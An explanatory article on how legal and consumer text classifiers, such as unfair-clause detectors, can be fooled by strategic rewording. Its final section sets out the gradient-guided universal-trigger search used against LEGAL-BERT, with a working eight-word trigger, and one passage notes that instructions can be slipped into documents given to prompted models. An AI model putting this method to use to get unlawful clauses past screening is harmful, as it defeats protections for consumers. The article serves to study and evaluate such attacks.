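# Adversarial robustness of text classifiers in consumer and legal decisions

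## What these classifiers decide and who gains from fooling them

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels, or a score that a simple rule turns into a label. Spam filters are a familiar example. Consumer groups and at least one national authority now use classifiers to look for unlawful clauses in contracts, and the same technique can sort court filings or screen claims and applications. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier keeps giving the right label when somebody has worded the text to get a wrong one. It matters in legal and consumer decisions because the people who write the texts often benefit from mistakes, which tend to harm someone else.

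### From a clause to a label

Under German law, an online shop's terms and conditions can set interest on buyers' late payments at five percentage points above the base rate. The same clause with "six" in place of "five" is void. Braun and Matthes (2021) use this example in *NLP for Consumer Protection* to show that a lawful clause and an unlawful one can differ by a single word.

A modern classifier handles the clause in stages. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. Layers of arithmetic then mix these lists, so that the numbers for "six" come to depend on "interest" and "percentage points" nearby. Braun and Matthes used a German version of BERT, a widely used language model, with 12 such layers and 110 million adjustable numbers. A last layer reduces everything to one number per label, $z_{void}$ and $z_{valid}$,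 and a standard formula converts the pair into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p_{void} = \frac{e^{z_{void}}}{e^{z_{void}} + e^{z_{valid}}}$$

If the two numbers are 2.0 and 0.5, the score is 0.82. The program then labels the same clause "void" if the threshold is 0.5 and "valid" if it is 0.9. People often call the score a probability, but someone has to check it against real cases to find out whether 82 in 100 clauses with that score are void.

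A false negative is a void clause that the program fails to flag, as when it passes the six-point clause as valid. A false positive is a valid clause that it flags, as when it marks the five-point clause as void. Precision is the share of flagged clauses that really are void, and recall is the share of void clauses that the program flags.

Braun and Matthes tested their classifier on 237 clauses, of which 45 were void. It found 41 of the 45, a recall of 0.91. They report accuracy (the share of all labels that are right), precision and recall as 0.9 each, but those figures can't all describe the void clauses. With only four misses, an accuracy that rounds to 0.9 implies at least eight false positives, which would make precision 0.84 at best. The published precision is probably an average over both labels. About a fifth of the test clauses were void, compared with roughly 6 per cent in the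 24 complete sets of real contract terms that their experts reviewed. On contracts like those, a program that labelled every clause valid would be about 94 per cent accurate without finding any void clauses.

The correct labels are less certain than these figures suggest. Two experts independently judged each newly collected clause. Before discussing their differences, they agreed on 76 per cent of the annotations for complete contracts and 64 per cent for hand-picked clauses. Only a court can make the final decision that a clause is void.

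An adversarial example is a text deliberately altered to make the classifier give the wrong label. Suppose the trader keeps the six points but repeatedly rewrites the rest of the sentence until the score drops below the threshold. The clause still costs a late-paying buyer the same amount, and a careful lawyer would still call it void. Changing "six" to "five" would also produce the label "valid", but that label would be correct because the clause would then be lawful.

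Whether such rewriting is a realistic worry depends on the threat model, meaning who the attacker is, what they want, what they can change and what they know about the classifier. In the example, the attacker is the trader, who wants the classifier to label a void clause "valid". The trader wrote the contract and can change every word of it, as long as the extra point of interest survives. How much the trader knows about the classifier varies a good deal between tools. The CLAUDETTE project at the European University Institute has offered its detector of unfair terms as a web service, and a trader could test one draft after another on a service like that. Braun and Matthes built their detector for consumer advocates, and they point out that companies therefore cannot directly test different versions of a clause on it.

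### Unfair terms in consumer contracts

Of the uses considered here, contract screening has the longest public record. Consumers can accept or refuse a bank's or phone company's standard terms, but they cannot negotiate them. Under Polish law, according to *Abusive clauses* by the national consumer authority, UOKiK, a term that the consumer did not negotiate individually is not binding if it shapes their rights and duties contrary to good customs and grossly violates their interests. One example is a clause that frees the trader from liability for failing to perform. Clauses that set the price are exempt if their wording is unambiguous. *AI in search of unfairness* (2022), a study from the CLAUDETTE project, focuses on five categories: limits on liability, one-sided changes to the contract or service, one-sided termination, removal of content, and arbitration.

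A clause with no legal force can still harm consumers. *Consumer Protection in the Digital Era* (Braun, Scepankova and colleagues, 2019) explains that the sums at stake in online shopping are often so small that consumers avoid legal steps even when they are in the right. It also cites studies with more than 45,000 participants in which only 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of customers read a shop's terms. So buyers pay interest or give up refunds under clauses that a court would strike out.

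Braun and colleagues built one prototype for shoppers and another for consumer groups, both of which relied mostly on hand-written rules to assess clauses. A shopper enters a web shop's address and gets a verdict on each clause about returns or warranty. A thumbs up marks terms more generous than the law demands, a thumbs down marks illegal ones, and a neutral sign marks terms that meet the legal minimum. The argument for serving consumer groups is that they can take a trader to court and force a change that benefits every customer. By 2021 two German groups were running the later BERT classifier in test mode, and Braun and Matthes credit their project with ten cease-and-desist orders.

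UOKiK, the Polish authority, uses a tool of this kind in its official work. In 2021 it held a competition, co-funded by the European Union, for software that finds illegal clauses in consumer contracts. Poland's National Information Processing Institute (OPI PIB) won, and describes its system, ARBUZ, as combining search methods with transformer models, the family that includes BERT. ARBUZ covers the work from analysing a contract to generating documents. According to an undated article for lawyers, Chambers' *AI is reviewing your contract templates online right now*, UOKiK has used the tool since the start of 2023. It was trained on the official register of abusive clauses, among other sources, and a crawler searches the web for contract templates, so the authority no longer has to wait for complaints. Derszniak (2025), in *Checklist for consumer protection agencies deploying AI*, confirmed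 on the authority's behalf in July 2025 that it was using an AI tool to screen templates.

Officials make the final decision. In *Deploying AI-based tools*, two of the authority's lawyers, Doering-Szyrszeń and Szafran (2025), told other agencies that a person with relevant professional knowledge should verify the results and that the tool needs continuous human training and supervision. Human review guards against false positives but does much less about false negatives, because an official who checks the flagged clauses may never look at the others. For 2025, UOKiK counted 38,742 signals from the market on consumer matters of all kinds, 16 new proceedings on model clauses and three decisions in such cases. At this volume, a clause the program misses may well go unread until somebody complains.

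One clause can have large consequences, because a UOKiK decision against a template covers all the consumers who signed it with that trader. In 2025 the authority required PayPal to refund its Polish users 150 per cent of the fees it had charged under contested provisions. The case centred on an unfair clause about changing the agreement.

GESSEL's *UOKiK to deploy a robo regulator* (2021), a law firm's note written after the press had reported on the competition, claims that many companies had told their lawyers to remove abusive clauses from their terms before the tool even existed. This is compliance, and presumably what the authority hoped for, but it is also some evidence that drafters adjust their wording to a classifier. Companies that wanted to keep such clauses also knew the tool was coming. Businesses could compare their terms with the register of prohibited clauses until its legal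 basis lapsed on 17 April 2026, as UOKiK had announced in a letter. The register contained many of the examples ARBUZ was trained on, so drafters could read them.

### Court filings, complaints and applications

In a court, a triage program assigns each incoming document a category or a priority, and a summarising program gives the clerk or judge a shorter version to read. What a summary leaves out can decide a matter just as a label can. A party or its lawyer writes the filing, and if their wording lifts a weak application up the queue or keeps an awkward fact out of the summary, it harms the opposing party and the litigants whose cases wait longer. Unlike consumer contracts, court filings usually go to an opponent who has a lawyer to read them and a reason to object. This protection is weaker where the sorting happens before the other side has responded, or where nobody outside the court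 sees the summary.

Complaints to a public agency raise a different problem, since most of the people who write them are asking for help. UNCTAD's *Checklist for consumer protection agencies deploying Artificial Intelligence*, which the Polish and Salvadoran authorities drafted for the United Nations trade and development body, gives sorting complaints by priority within a set time as an example of a suitable goal. It is unclear how many agencies do this. Digital Watch's *AI Technology* (2023), a machine-written account of a session at the Internet Governance Forum, cites the consumer-law scholar Christine Riefa as saying that 40 to 45 per cent of surveyed authorities use AI tools. That figure covers tools of every kind, and a machine-written account is a weak source. An honest complainant can lose out if the program wrongly gives an urgent case low priority. Someone who has learned which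 words the program treats as urgent can push that case further down by using them in their own complaint.

People who submit insurance claims, benefit claims or job applications are often the weaker party. An applicant who uses careful wording to get an undeserved "yes" from the classifier takes a place from another applicant or money from a common fund. But an applicant whom the classifier wrongly rejects is harmed by the error, and may well regard careful wording as self-defence. Writing with the classifier in mind is therefore cheating only if the wording hides the facts on which the decision should rest.

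| Text | Who writes it | Who relies on the label | Wrong label that favours the author | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer contract | Trader or its lawyers | Consumer, consumer group or authority | Void clause passes as valid | Every customer who accepts the template |
| Court filing | A party or its lawyer | Clerk or judge | Weak filing gets priority | Opposing party; litigants further down the queue |
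| Complaint | Consumer, or someone posing as one | Agency staff | Minor complaint ranks as urgent | Consumers with more serious complaints |
| Claim or application | Claimant or applicant | Insurer, public office or employer | Ineligible case passes | Rival applicants; those who pay into the fund |

### Three kinds of classifier

Three kinds of program produce these labels, and each can be attacked in different ways. A fine-tuned classifier is a language model trained further on labelled examples of one task. Braun and Matthes trained theirs on four-fifths of a collection of 1,186 clauses, and it can only return "void" or "valid". A Polish dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, has the same form, with contract text as the input and "safe" or "abusive" as the label. A prompted language model is a general-purpose model that receives a written instruction together with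 the document and replies in prose, from which a person or another program takes the answer. Doering-Szyrszeń and Szafran describe a trial in which their authority tested a GPT chatbot on dark patterns (web designs that manipulate shoppers) and found that staff had to supervise it and correct wrong observations. Because the instruction and the document reach the model as one stream of text, whoever wrote the document can try to slip in instructions too. A decision model is a language model built to return a typed answer, such as yes or no, one option from a list or a level on a scale, with a probability attached. An office can then automate every decision above a chosen probability and send the rest to staff. This gives an attacker a reason to target the probability as well as the answer, because an edit that raises the probability of a wrong answer may keep the case away from the staff who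 would have caught it.

### Why average accuracy does not answer the question

Accuracy on a test set is an average over texts written almost entirely by people who had never heard of the classifier. It estimates how often the classifier is right on similar texts. A trader who wants to keep a void clause looks for a wording that passes, and needs only one. A recall of 0.91 doesn't show whether any wording with the same legal effect as the six-point clause would be labelled "valid", or how hard that wording would be to find. Two classifiers with the same recall on ordinary clauses could differ widely in how easy they are to fool, if one depends on a few phrases that a drafter can avoid and the other detects the interest rate itself.

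Using a classifier also changes the texts it will have to classify. Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022) observe in *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* that tools that warn consumers about unfair clauses give drafters an incentive to find wording that gets past the screening. Braun and Matthes expected the same of their own system. They wrote that if such a tool came into wide use, it might catch mostly honest mistakes and miss most of the clauses that traders had deliberately drafted against consumers. They based this forecast on the history of search engines and computer security, where attempts to game the ranking or the filter have never stopped. If they are right, the tool would do worst on the traders it most needs to catch, and testing it on clauses collected before its launch could not reveal this.

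Reuse makes the average even more misleading. A missed clause counts once in a test set, but a trader puts the same standard contract before every customer, and other shops can reuse wording that has worked. If 100,000 people accept the contract, one false negative affects all of them, and the trader had to find the wording only once.

An unfair clause that the program misses is less likely to be noticed than a lawful clause that it wrongly flags. When a lawful clause is flagged, the trader has a motive to protest, and the expert who checks the flag can correct the error. A consumer who sees an unfair clause rated "fair" has no reason to object and, because few people read the terms, almost no chance of finding the problem unaided. UNCTAD suggests accuracy, speed and user satisfaction as starting points for monitoring a tool once it is live. All three could hold steady while traders reworded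 clauses to avoid detection, because accuracy figures drawn from the cases that staff review would leave out the clauses that nobody flagged. Those clauses would also be missing from the corrections that developers use to train the next version.

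## Theory: when a changed text is still the same case

A definition of robustness has to cover the worst change a writer could make to a text without changing its correct label. This worst case can be written as a single formula, but a lawyer has to judge whether the correct label has stayed the same.

### Robustness as a worst case

For a classifier $f$, the expected cost under attack is

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{x'\in S(x),\;O(x')=y}\ell\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

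Here $x$ is a text as first written, and $y$ is its correct label. $D$ is the stream of texts that the classifier will receive, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that stream. $S(x)$ is the set of versions that the attacker may submit under the threat model, including the unaltered original. $O$ is an imagined labelling oracle that always returns the correct label, so $O(x')=y$ restricts the attacker to versions $x'$ whose correct label is still $y$. The loss $\ell$ is zero when the classifier's answer is right, and $\max$ means that the attacker submits the permitted version with the highest loss.

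If every error counts as 1, $R(f)$ is the share of texts for which the classifier mislabels at least one permitted version. Braun and Matthes's classifier detected 41 of 45 void clauses, an error rate of 9 per cent on the void clauses as collected. Suppose, for illustration, that a drafter could find permitted versions of 20 of those 41 that the classifier would miss. Its error rate on void clauses under attack would then be 53 per cent (24 of 45).

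Much of the research omits the condition on $O$ from the formula. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that researchers working on images customarily cap the size of the change and assume that any change within the cap preserves the true label. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) compares three definitions, one of which depends only on whether the classifier's output changed. Under that definition, a classifier fails even if it correctly passes the late-payment clause after "six" is changed to "five". *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) argues that such a change should not count as adversarial, and that counting it creates an illusory conflict between accuracy and robustness. If the formula includes the condition on $O$, a classifier that always agreed with the oracle would have a robust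 error of zero.

### Four edits to a liability clause

A shop's terms might include the clause "If defective goods cause damage, the seller shall compensate the buyer within 30 days." We assume a lawyer would label it fair.

| Edit | New text | Legal effect | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | If faulty goods cause damage, the seller shall compensate the buyer within 30 days. | Same, unless the contract defines "defective" | Fair |
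| Reordering | The seller shall compensate the buyer within 30 days if defective goods cause damage. | Same | Fair |
| "May" for "shall" | If defective goods cause damage, the seller may compensate the buyer within 30 days. | A duty to pay becomes a choice | Probably unfair |
| Added exception | If defective goods cause damage, the seller shall compensate the buyer within 30 days, except for damage to other property. | The seller pays for less | Depends on the exception and the governing law |

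These answers rely on an ordinary reading of the words and don't establish general rules about types of edit. If another clause defines "defective goods", a buyer with "faulty" goods may fall outside the definition. The reordering in the table is harmless, but the same words can also be rearranged to read "If defective goods cause damage within 30 days, the seller shall compensate the buyer", which turns the deadline for payment into a limit on which damage counts. Even "may" might not release the seller, because the general law might require the seller to pay regardless of its terms. The clause would then mislead buyers about a right they still have.

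The exception shows that a clause's legal effect can change while its label stays the same. If the seller excludes damage that the buyer caused on purpose, the duty shrinks, but the clause probably remains fair. The formula depends only on the label. A tester who allows no change of legal effect will avoid mistakes about the condition but will miss some attacks. For example, a trader could shorten the payment period from 30 days to 28, which is a real gain for the buyer, if the new wording helped an unlawful exception get past the classifier.

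Testers would like software to do this checking, because an attack program can produce thousands of rewordings and lawyers are expensive. *LexFlip* (Baral, 2026) tested whether the usual similarity measures could do it, using 373 small edits to Quebec statutes in French. The edits reversed or altered the statutes' legal force, for instance by replacing *doit* (must) with *peut* (may), but left about 93 per cent of the words unchanged. On a scale from an identical sentence to an unrelated one, seven widely used measures placed the edited sentences only 2 to 4 per cent of the way towards "unrelated". A language model that graded how well the edits preserved legal meaning gave an average of 6.69 out of ten. It gave 4.72 when a duty had become a permission but 8.02 when a permission had become a duty, although both edits change the law.

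The best performer was a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When run in both directions, it moved 67 per cent of the way. But it gave a sentence paired with itself an average score of only 0.78 out of 1, so a strict cut-off would reject many harmless edits. Baral also warns that such models train on many negations and contrasts like his, and he did not test them on paraphrases that keep the meaning. He based his labels on definitions, not on lawyers' ratings. None of these tools can yet replace $O$, and an attack success rate that relies on one may include flips where the classifier was right.

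### When the law changes and the label does not

Suppose the classifier still returns "fair" after "may" has replaced "shall". Its output hasn't changed, so a test that looks for flipped labels will find nothing wrong. Tramèr and colleagues call this an invariance failure and distinguish it from the more familiar sensitivity failure, in which a harmless edit flips the label. If the classifier labelled the original correctly, the two are

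$$\text{sensitivity: } f(x')\neq f(x),\; O(x')=O(x) \qquad \text{invariance: } f(x')=f(x),\; O(x')\neq O(x)$$

A trader can use either failure to get an unfair term past the classifier. If the classifier flags "the seller may compensate the buyer", the trader can try "the seller will gladly consider compensating the buyer", which also promises no money, and hope that the warmer wording changes the label. Or the trader can take a clause that already passes, change "shall" to "may", and hope that it still passes.

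A tester can look for invariance failures with contrast sets, which Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. An expert takes a text from the test set and makes small changes that typically alter its correct label. The classifier is consistent on the set only if it labels the original and every variant correctly. For the liability clause, the set might contain the original, the version with "may" and the version that limits the cover to the first 30 days. A classifier that labels all three as fair is not consistent on the set, even though it labels the original correctly.

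Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten existing datasets. On film reviews, a BERT classifier's accuracy fell from 93.8 per cent on the originals to 84.2 per cent on the variants, and it was consistent on 77.8 per cent of sets. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, another model's accuracy fell from 86.1 to 71.1 per cent, and it was consistent on 59 per cent of sets. People who had not written the film-review variants scored about 94 per cent on both versions, so the variants were not simply harder. The models are six years old and their scores are out of date, but the method can be applied to newer models. Most variants took one to three minutes to write, though a legal variant would probably take longer. Gardner and colleagues also point out that a contrast set can only reveal failures, since a perfect score does not show how a model would perform on variants that nobody wrote.

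Models fail in the same way on legal texts. Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, used a language model to plant flaws such as ambiguous terms and missing provisions in more than 7,500 contracts, and found that the models they tested often missed the subtle ones. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, studied Chinese criminal cases in which a change to one decisive fact meant the charge no longer held. Models often still answered that the prosecution had established the charge.

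### Why curing one failure can worsen the other

Suppose a developer trains the contract classifier to give the same label to every text that differs from a training example by at most two words. This should protect it against misspellings and single synonyms, but it also trains the classifier to treat "may" the same as "shall" and a 6% interest rate the same as a 5% rate. The harmless reordering in the table moves most of the sentence and so exceeds the two-word limit, which means the classifier may still label it differently. A wider limit would include the reordering, but also many more edits that change the legal meaning.

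Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to how distance between texts is measured. A measure fits the task only if every text with the same correct label as the original is closer to it than any text with a different label. Counting changed words doesn't meet this condition. They prove that building a measure that does is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had one could label a new text correctly every time by copying the label of the nearest text whose label is known.

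Tramèr and colleagues showed the damage on pictures of handwritten digits. They used an image classifier with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated set alters the label. The certificate guaranteed at least 87 per cent accuracy as long as no pixel's brightness changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers altered 100 images within that limit, aiming to turn one digit into another. The classifier's answers matched the original labels 96 per cent of the time, but they matched what people saw in the altered images only 63 per cent of the time. On 50 images altered by hand, they matched what people saw only 12 per cent of the time. The proof was correct, but it covered changes that turned one digit into another.

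Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) found the same trade-off for text in *Balanced Adversarial Training*. They trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and randomly swapped in synonyms during training to make it robust. The success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36 to 11 per cent. But the success rate of antonym attacks, which replace a word with its opposite and succeed if the model's answer stays the same, rose from 56 to 63 per cent. The researchers then trained the model to represent a sentence as more similar to its synonym versions and less similar to its antonym versions. In the better of two variants, synonym attacks succeeded about 26 per cent of the time and antonym attacks about 34 per cent. Both rates are lower than with ordinary training, though the model is much less robust to synonyms than with synonym training alone. The trade-off therefore depends partly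 on what the developer trains for.

The results of Wang and colleagues are a reason for caution about using contrasting pairs as a remedy in law. They built 11,478 pairs of Chinese criminal cases that differ in one decisive condition, so that the facts establish the charge in only one case of each pair. An eight-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on such pairs was almost perfect on new pairs of the same kind. They then tested it on cases from two other collections, after removing the decisive facts or leaving only the accusation. The model wrongly found the charge established in 94 and 96.5 per cent of these cases, up from 85 and 63 per cent before fine-tuning. It had probably learned clues to how the researchers constructed the pairs. A contract classifier trained on machine-made swaps of "may" and "shall" could go wrong in the same way.

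### What rewording costs and what it earns

The formula for robustness assumes an attacker who will use any permitted edit that works, but rewriting takes effort and dropping a term loses money. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) bring in these costs in *Strategic Classification*, which treats the matter as a game with two moves. A player called Jury publishes a classifier. A player called Contestant sees it and may change their input before Jury's classifier labels it, at a cost that both players know. Contestant picks the version that maximises the gain from the label minus the cost of the change:

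$$\Delta(x)=\arg\max_{x'}\big[g(f(x'))-c(x,x')\big]$$

Here $g$ is the label's value to Contestant, $c(x,x')$ is the cost of turning $x$ into $x'$, and $\arg\max$ selects the version with the largest difference.

Suppose a trader gains 10 if the classifier labels the contract "fair" and nothing if it does not. Rewording the unfair term so that it passes costs 2, and removing it costs 15 in lost income. Rewording therefore nets 8, removing the term loses 5, and doing nothing yields 0, so the trader rewords. The table uses different numbers.

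| Gain from "fair" | Cost of rewording | Cost of removal | Net if reworded | Net if removed | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 15 | 8 | −5 | Reword |
| 10 | 12 | 15 | −2 | −5 | Do nothing |
| 20 | 2 | 15 | 18 | 5 | Reword |
| 20 | 18 | 15 | 2 | 5 | Remove the term |
| 10 | 12 | 6 | −2 | 4 | Remove the term |

A trader complies honestly, by removing the unfair term, only when removal costs less than rewording and less than a favourable label is worth. A more robust classifier makes rewording more expensive, but in the second row, where this is the only change, the trader keeps the term and accepts a correct, unfavourable label. Larger fines make a favourable label worth more, but in the third row, where they are the only change, they just make evasion more profitable. Both changes are needed for the trader to remove the term, as in the fourth row.

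Jury moves first and can plan for the response. It might demand a safety margin by passing only clauses that score well below the usual "void" threshold of 0.5. In the first row, the trader pays 2 to lower a clause's score from, say, 0.82 to below 0.5. If further reductions cost about the same, a budget of 10 would get the clause under any threshold Jury might set. If each reduction of 0.1 cost 2 instead, a threshold of 0.32 would stop this trader, but the classifier would then flag lawful clauses that score between 0.32 and 0.5 unless their authors also paid to reword them.

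It is better to rely on features that are hard to fake. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spammer who can't remove a malware link from a message without defeating the message's purpose. The extra point of interest is the equivalent in the late-payment clause. On reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when the assumed cost function was only roughly right and there was little gaming. However, they prove that for general cost functions, even approximating the best classifier is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false, no fast method will always find even a classifier that small adjustments cannot improve.

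### Where the model departs from contract screening

Hardt and colleagues assume that Contestant knows the classifier. They argue that secrets leak and that outsiders can often work out the rules from the decisions. The assumption fits a public web service better than a tool that only an authority can run. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) relaxes it by giving the people being assessed only a set of beliefs about which classifier they face. This uncertainty may not deter the trader in the first row. If the reworded clause passes with probability $p$, the expected gain is $10p-2$, so the attempt is worthwhile whenever $p$ is above 0.2. To deter this trader, secrecy would have to make at least four in five attempts fail, and a larger share if the label were worth more.

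The cost of a change is harder to find out than how the classifier works. A consumer authority can't easily see how much a clause earns, and a single figure doesn't show how costs grow with the number of customers. As that number rises, an unfair term brings in more income and the label presumably becomes more valuable, but the drafting bill hardly changes. With ten times the customers, the first row becomes a gain of 100, a removal cost of 150 and a rewording cost that is still about 2. The model therefore predicts that firms will be most tempted to reword unfair terms where those terms would harm the most people. It leaves out reputation and professional duty, which may restrain a large firm's lawyers more than a small shop's owner.

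The measure of success fits contracts worst of all. Jury scores a point when the final label matches the correct label of the *original* input. That makes sense in the opening example of Hardt and colleagues, where parents buy an attic full of unread books because a school treats books at home as a sign of a promising pupil, but the child is no better prepared. A trader who removes an unfair term, however, has changed the contract. If 100 traders did so and the classifier labelled all 100 contracts "fair", those labels would count as 100 errors under the model, while a consumer authority would see complete success. Contract screening should be scored on the text that customers receive.

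### When lawyers disagree about the label

All of this assumes that $O$ exists, and a lawyer may object that it often doesn't. Whether a clause "grossly violates" consumers' interests is a matter of judgement, so a flipped label may only move the classifier from one defensible answer to another. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) supports this objection. Two annotators trained in French civil law read 1,015 pairings of a court decision with a legal article and judged whether the court had applied the article without citing it. They agreed on 66.6 per cent, with a kappa of 0.33, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A third annotator settled the other 339 cases, so one person's judgement decided a third of the "correct" labels. The study relates this disagreement to the philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between the core of a legal concept, where its application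 is clear, and the penumbra, where it is uncertain.

Averaging the opinions can hide a split between raters. Baral re-examined ratings by five law students of how well simplified insurance clauses kept their legal meaning. Three students gave an average of 7.61 out of 10 and the other two gave 4.34, so the overall mean of about 6.3 describes neither group. High agreement can also mislead. The three people who checked the flaws that Roy Choudhury and colleagues planted reached a kappa of 0.98, but they were language-technology experts, not lawyers, and a language model had already filtered out the doubtful cases.

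Testers can answer the objection by replacing the single correct label with a set of acceptable ones. Tramèr and colleagues counted an altered digit as a new digit only if at least 70 per cent of their human raters agreed on the new label. A panel of ten lawyers could use the same threshold. If nine call a clause unfair, only "unfair" is acceptable, but if they split six to four, both labels are acceptable. For a court that ranks filings from 1 to 5, the panel might accept either 2 or 3 for a particular filing. The robustness formula then counts an error only when an edit moves the classifier's answer outside the acceptable set.

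Under this rule, no wording of a clause in the penumbra can produce an error, so a trader could still exploit the classifier there by choosing whichever phrasing gets "fair". The panel should also judge whether two versions have the same legal effect. If so, both versions should get the same label, even when the lawyers can't agree on what it should be. The law students' ratings give reason to doubt that lawyers will agree more often on this narrower question, because the students were also comparing versions of a clause. A yes-or-no question about a one-word edit should be easier than rating a whole rewrite on a ten-point scale, but a tester would have to measure that.

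How the panel works also matters. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) sets out classifications of disagreement that separate real ambiguity from missing information and careless work. Showing the panel the whole contract would settle whether it defines "defective", and a second look would catch slips, leaving only the real dispute. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), written for Chinese judgments, calls for at least two people to label each text independently, for disputes over core concepts to go to an expert, and for a file of difficult issues. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) notes that many studies of legal language processing use a single annotator or report no agreement figures. Its team published every annotator's labels alongside the final ones, so that others can see which answers were disputed. The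 panel should also vote before seeing the classifier's output. Otherwise a tester could explain away a flip by declaring the clause contested afterwards.

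## Attack experiments on trained legal classifiers

In 2022 Xu and colleagues showed that inserting the same eight words into each clause made a detector of unfair contract terms miss most of the unfair clauses it had previously caught. As far as they knew, researchers on legal text had paid little attention to adversarial attacks until then. Their experiment is an early direct test on consumer contracts, but it was artificial because most of the inserted words were nonsense and the attackers had full access to the classifier.

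### The CLAUDETTE contracts

Xu and colleagues used a version of the CLAUDETTE project's data that contains 100 terms-of-service agreements from online platforms, divided into 20,417 clauses. Legal experts labelled a clause unfair if it created an unacceptable imbalance between the two parties' rights and obligations, and about one clause in ten was unfair. Two experts independently labelled ten further contracts and reached a kappa of 0.871, compared with 0.33 for the two annotators who read French court decisions.

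The labelling rules help to explain such close agreement. *Is It Worth Using LLMs for Unfair Clause Detection* (Panarelli, Galassi and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules for a later version of the dataset, with 142 contracts and nine categories of clause. In five of the categories, including one-sided changes to the contract and one-sided termination, the rules treat every clause on the subject as at least potentially unfair, so all 1,876 labels in those categories are "unfair". Annotators and classifiers therefore only have to recognise the subject. Training on these labels does little to teach a classifier the difference between a harsh termination clause and a mild one, and a trader who wants to evade it mainly has to disguise the clause's subject.

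Xu and colleagues split the data by contract, using 40 contracts for training, 40 for development and 20 for testing. Companies repeat their phrasing within a contract, so splitting by clause could have put near-copies of test clauses in the training set. The test contracts contained 3,784 clauses, about 405 of them unfair.

The target was LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT pretrained on legislation, contracts and court cases, which was then fine-tuned on the training contracts. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 97.7 per cent for the fair label and 80.1 per cent for the unfair one.

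### How the search finds a trigger

A universal trigger is a short string of words that causes wrong labels when someone inserts it into many different texts. The search looks for the string $t$ that does this best on average:

$$t^{*}=\arg\min_{t}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y},\,f(x;t))\big]$$

Here $x$ is an unfair clause from the collection $X$, $x;t$ is the same clause with the trigger inserted, and $\tilde{y}$ is the label the attacker wants, "fair". The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the classifier $f$ gives "fair" a high score, so $\arg\min$ selects the trigger that pushes the whole collection furthest towards "fair". A universal trigger has to work on every clause, whereas in the robustness formula an attacker can choose the best edit for each text separately. A drafter who tailored the inserted words to each clause could therefore, in principle, do at least as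 well as the universal trigger.

Trying every string is out of the question. With a vocabulary of some 30,000 tokens, there are about 27 trillion possible triggers of three tokens. The search takes a shortcut that depends on seeing inside the classifier:

1. It fills the trigger with a placeholder, such as "the the the", and inserts this into a batch of unfair clauses.
2. It runs the classifier, measures the loss and works backwards through the layers. The result is a gradient, a list showing how the loss would change if each number that represents a trigger word moved slightly.
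3. It uses the gradient to estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, how much the loss would change if that token replaced the current one.
4. It runs the classifier on the most promising replacements, keeps the few best partial triggers and extends them position by position, a procedure known as beam search.

The estimate in the third step is

$$\arg\min_{e'\in\mathcal{V}}\;\big[e'-e_{i}\big]^{\top}\nabla_{e_{i}}\mathcal{L}$$

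where $e_i$ is the list of numbers for the token now in position $i$, $e'$ is the list for a candidate from the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$, and $\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}$ is the gradient. Suppose each token had only two numbers, with "the" at (0, 0), and the gradient were (0.5, −1). Moving to "witness" at (−1, 2) gives −0.5 − 2 = −2.5, while moving to "refund" at (1, 1) gives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. "Witness" looks like the better replacement. The estimate assumes that the loss changes in a straight line, which is only roughly true, so the search has to check its candidates on the real classifier.

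Xu and colleagues searched for triggers on the development contracts and measured their effect on the test contracts. They tried three trigger lengths and three positions within the clause. One version of the search could use any token, and the other excluded word fragments and the special markers that separate sentences for the model.

### What the triggers did

Without a trigger, the score on unfair clauses was 80.1 per cent. The table gives the score after each attack.

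| Trigger length | Position in clause | Any token allowed | No fragments or markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Beginning | 56.7 | 58.4 |
| 3 | Middle | 59.9 | 60.8 |
| 3 | End | 60.2 | 62.9 |
| 5 | Beginning | 31.4 | 37.1 |
| 5 | Middle | 43.6 | 46.6 |
| 5 | End | 43.1 | 48.1 |
| 8 | Beginning | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| 8 | Middle | 16.9 | 19.7 |
| 8 | End | 19.2 | 22.6 |

Trigger length made the biggest difference, and clauses were most vulnerable to triggers placed at the beginning. The trigger that produced the 16.9 figure was "purchased another opponent shall testify unless actuarial opponent". Its first item, "purchased", is a fragment that the model treats as the end of a longer word. Excluding fragments and markers from triggers weakened the attack by only a few points.

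Xu and colleagues first give 80.1 per cent as the F1 score for the unfair label and later as the accuracy before the attacks, but these are different measures. A classifier with an F1 score of 80.1 per cent could be catching anywhere from 67 to 100 per cent of the unfair clauses. If the figures in the table are accuracies, the weakest three-word trigger may have lowered accuracy by as little as four percentage points. The eight-word triggers greatly reduced performance on any reading of the figures. If 80.1 per cent was the accuracy, the eight-word trigger above had an attack success rate of about 79 per cent.

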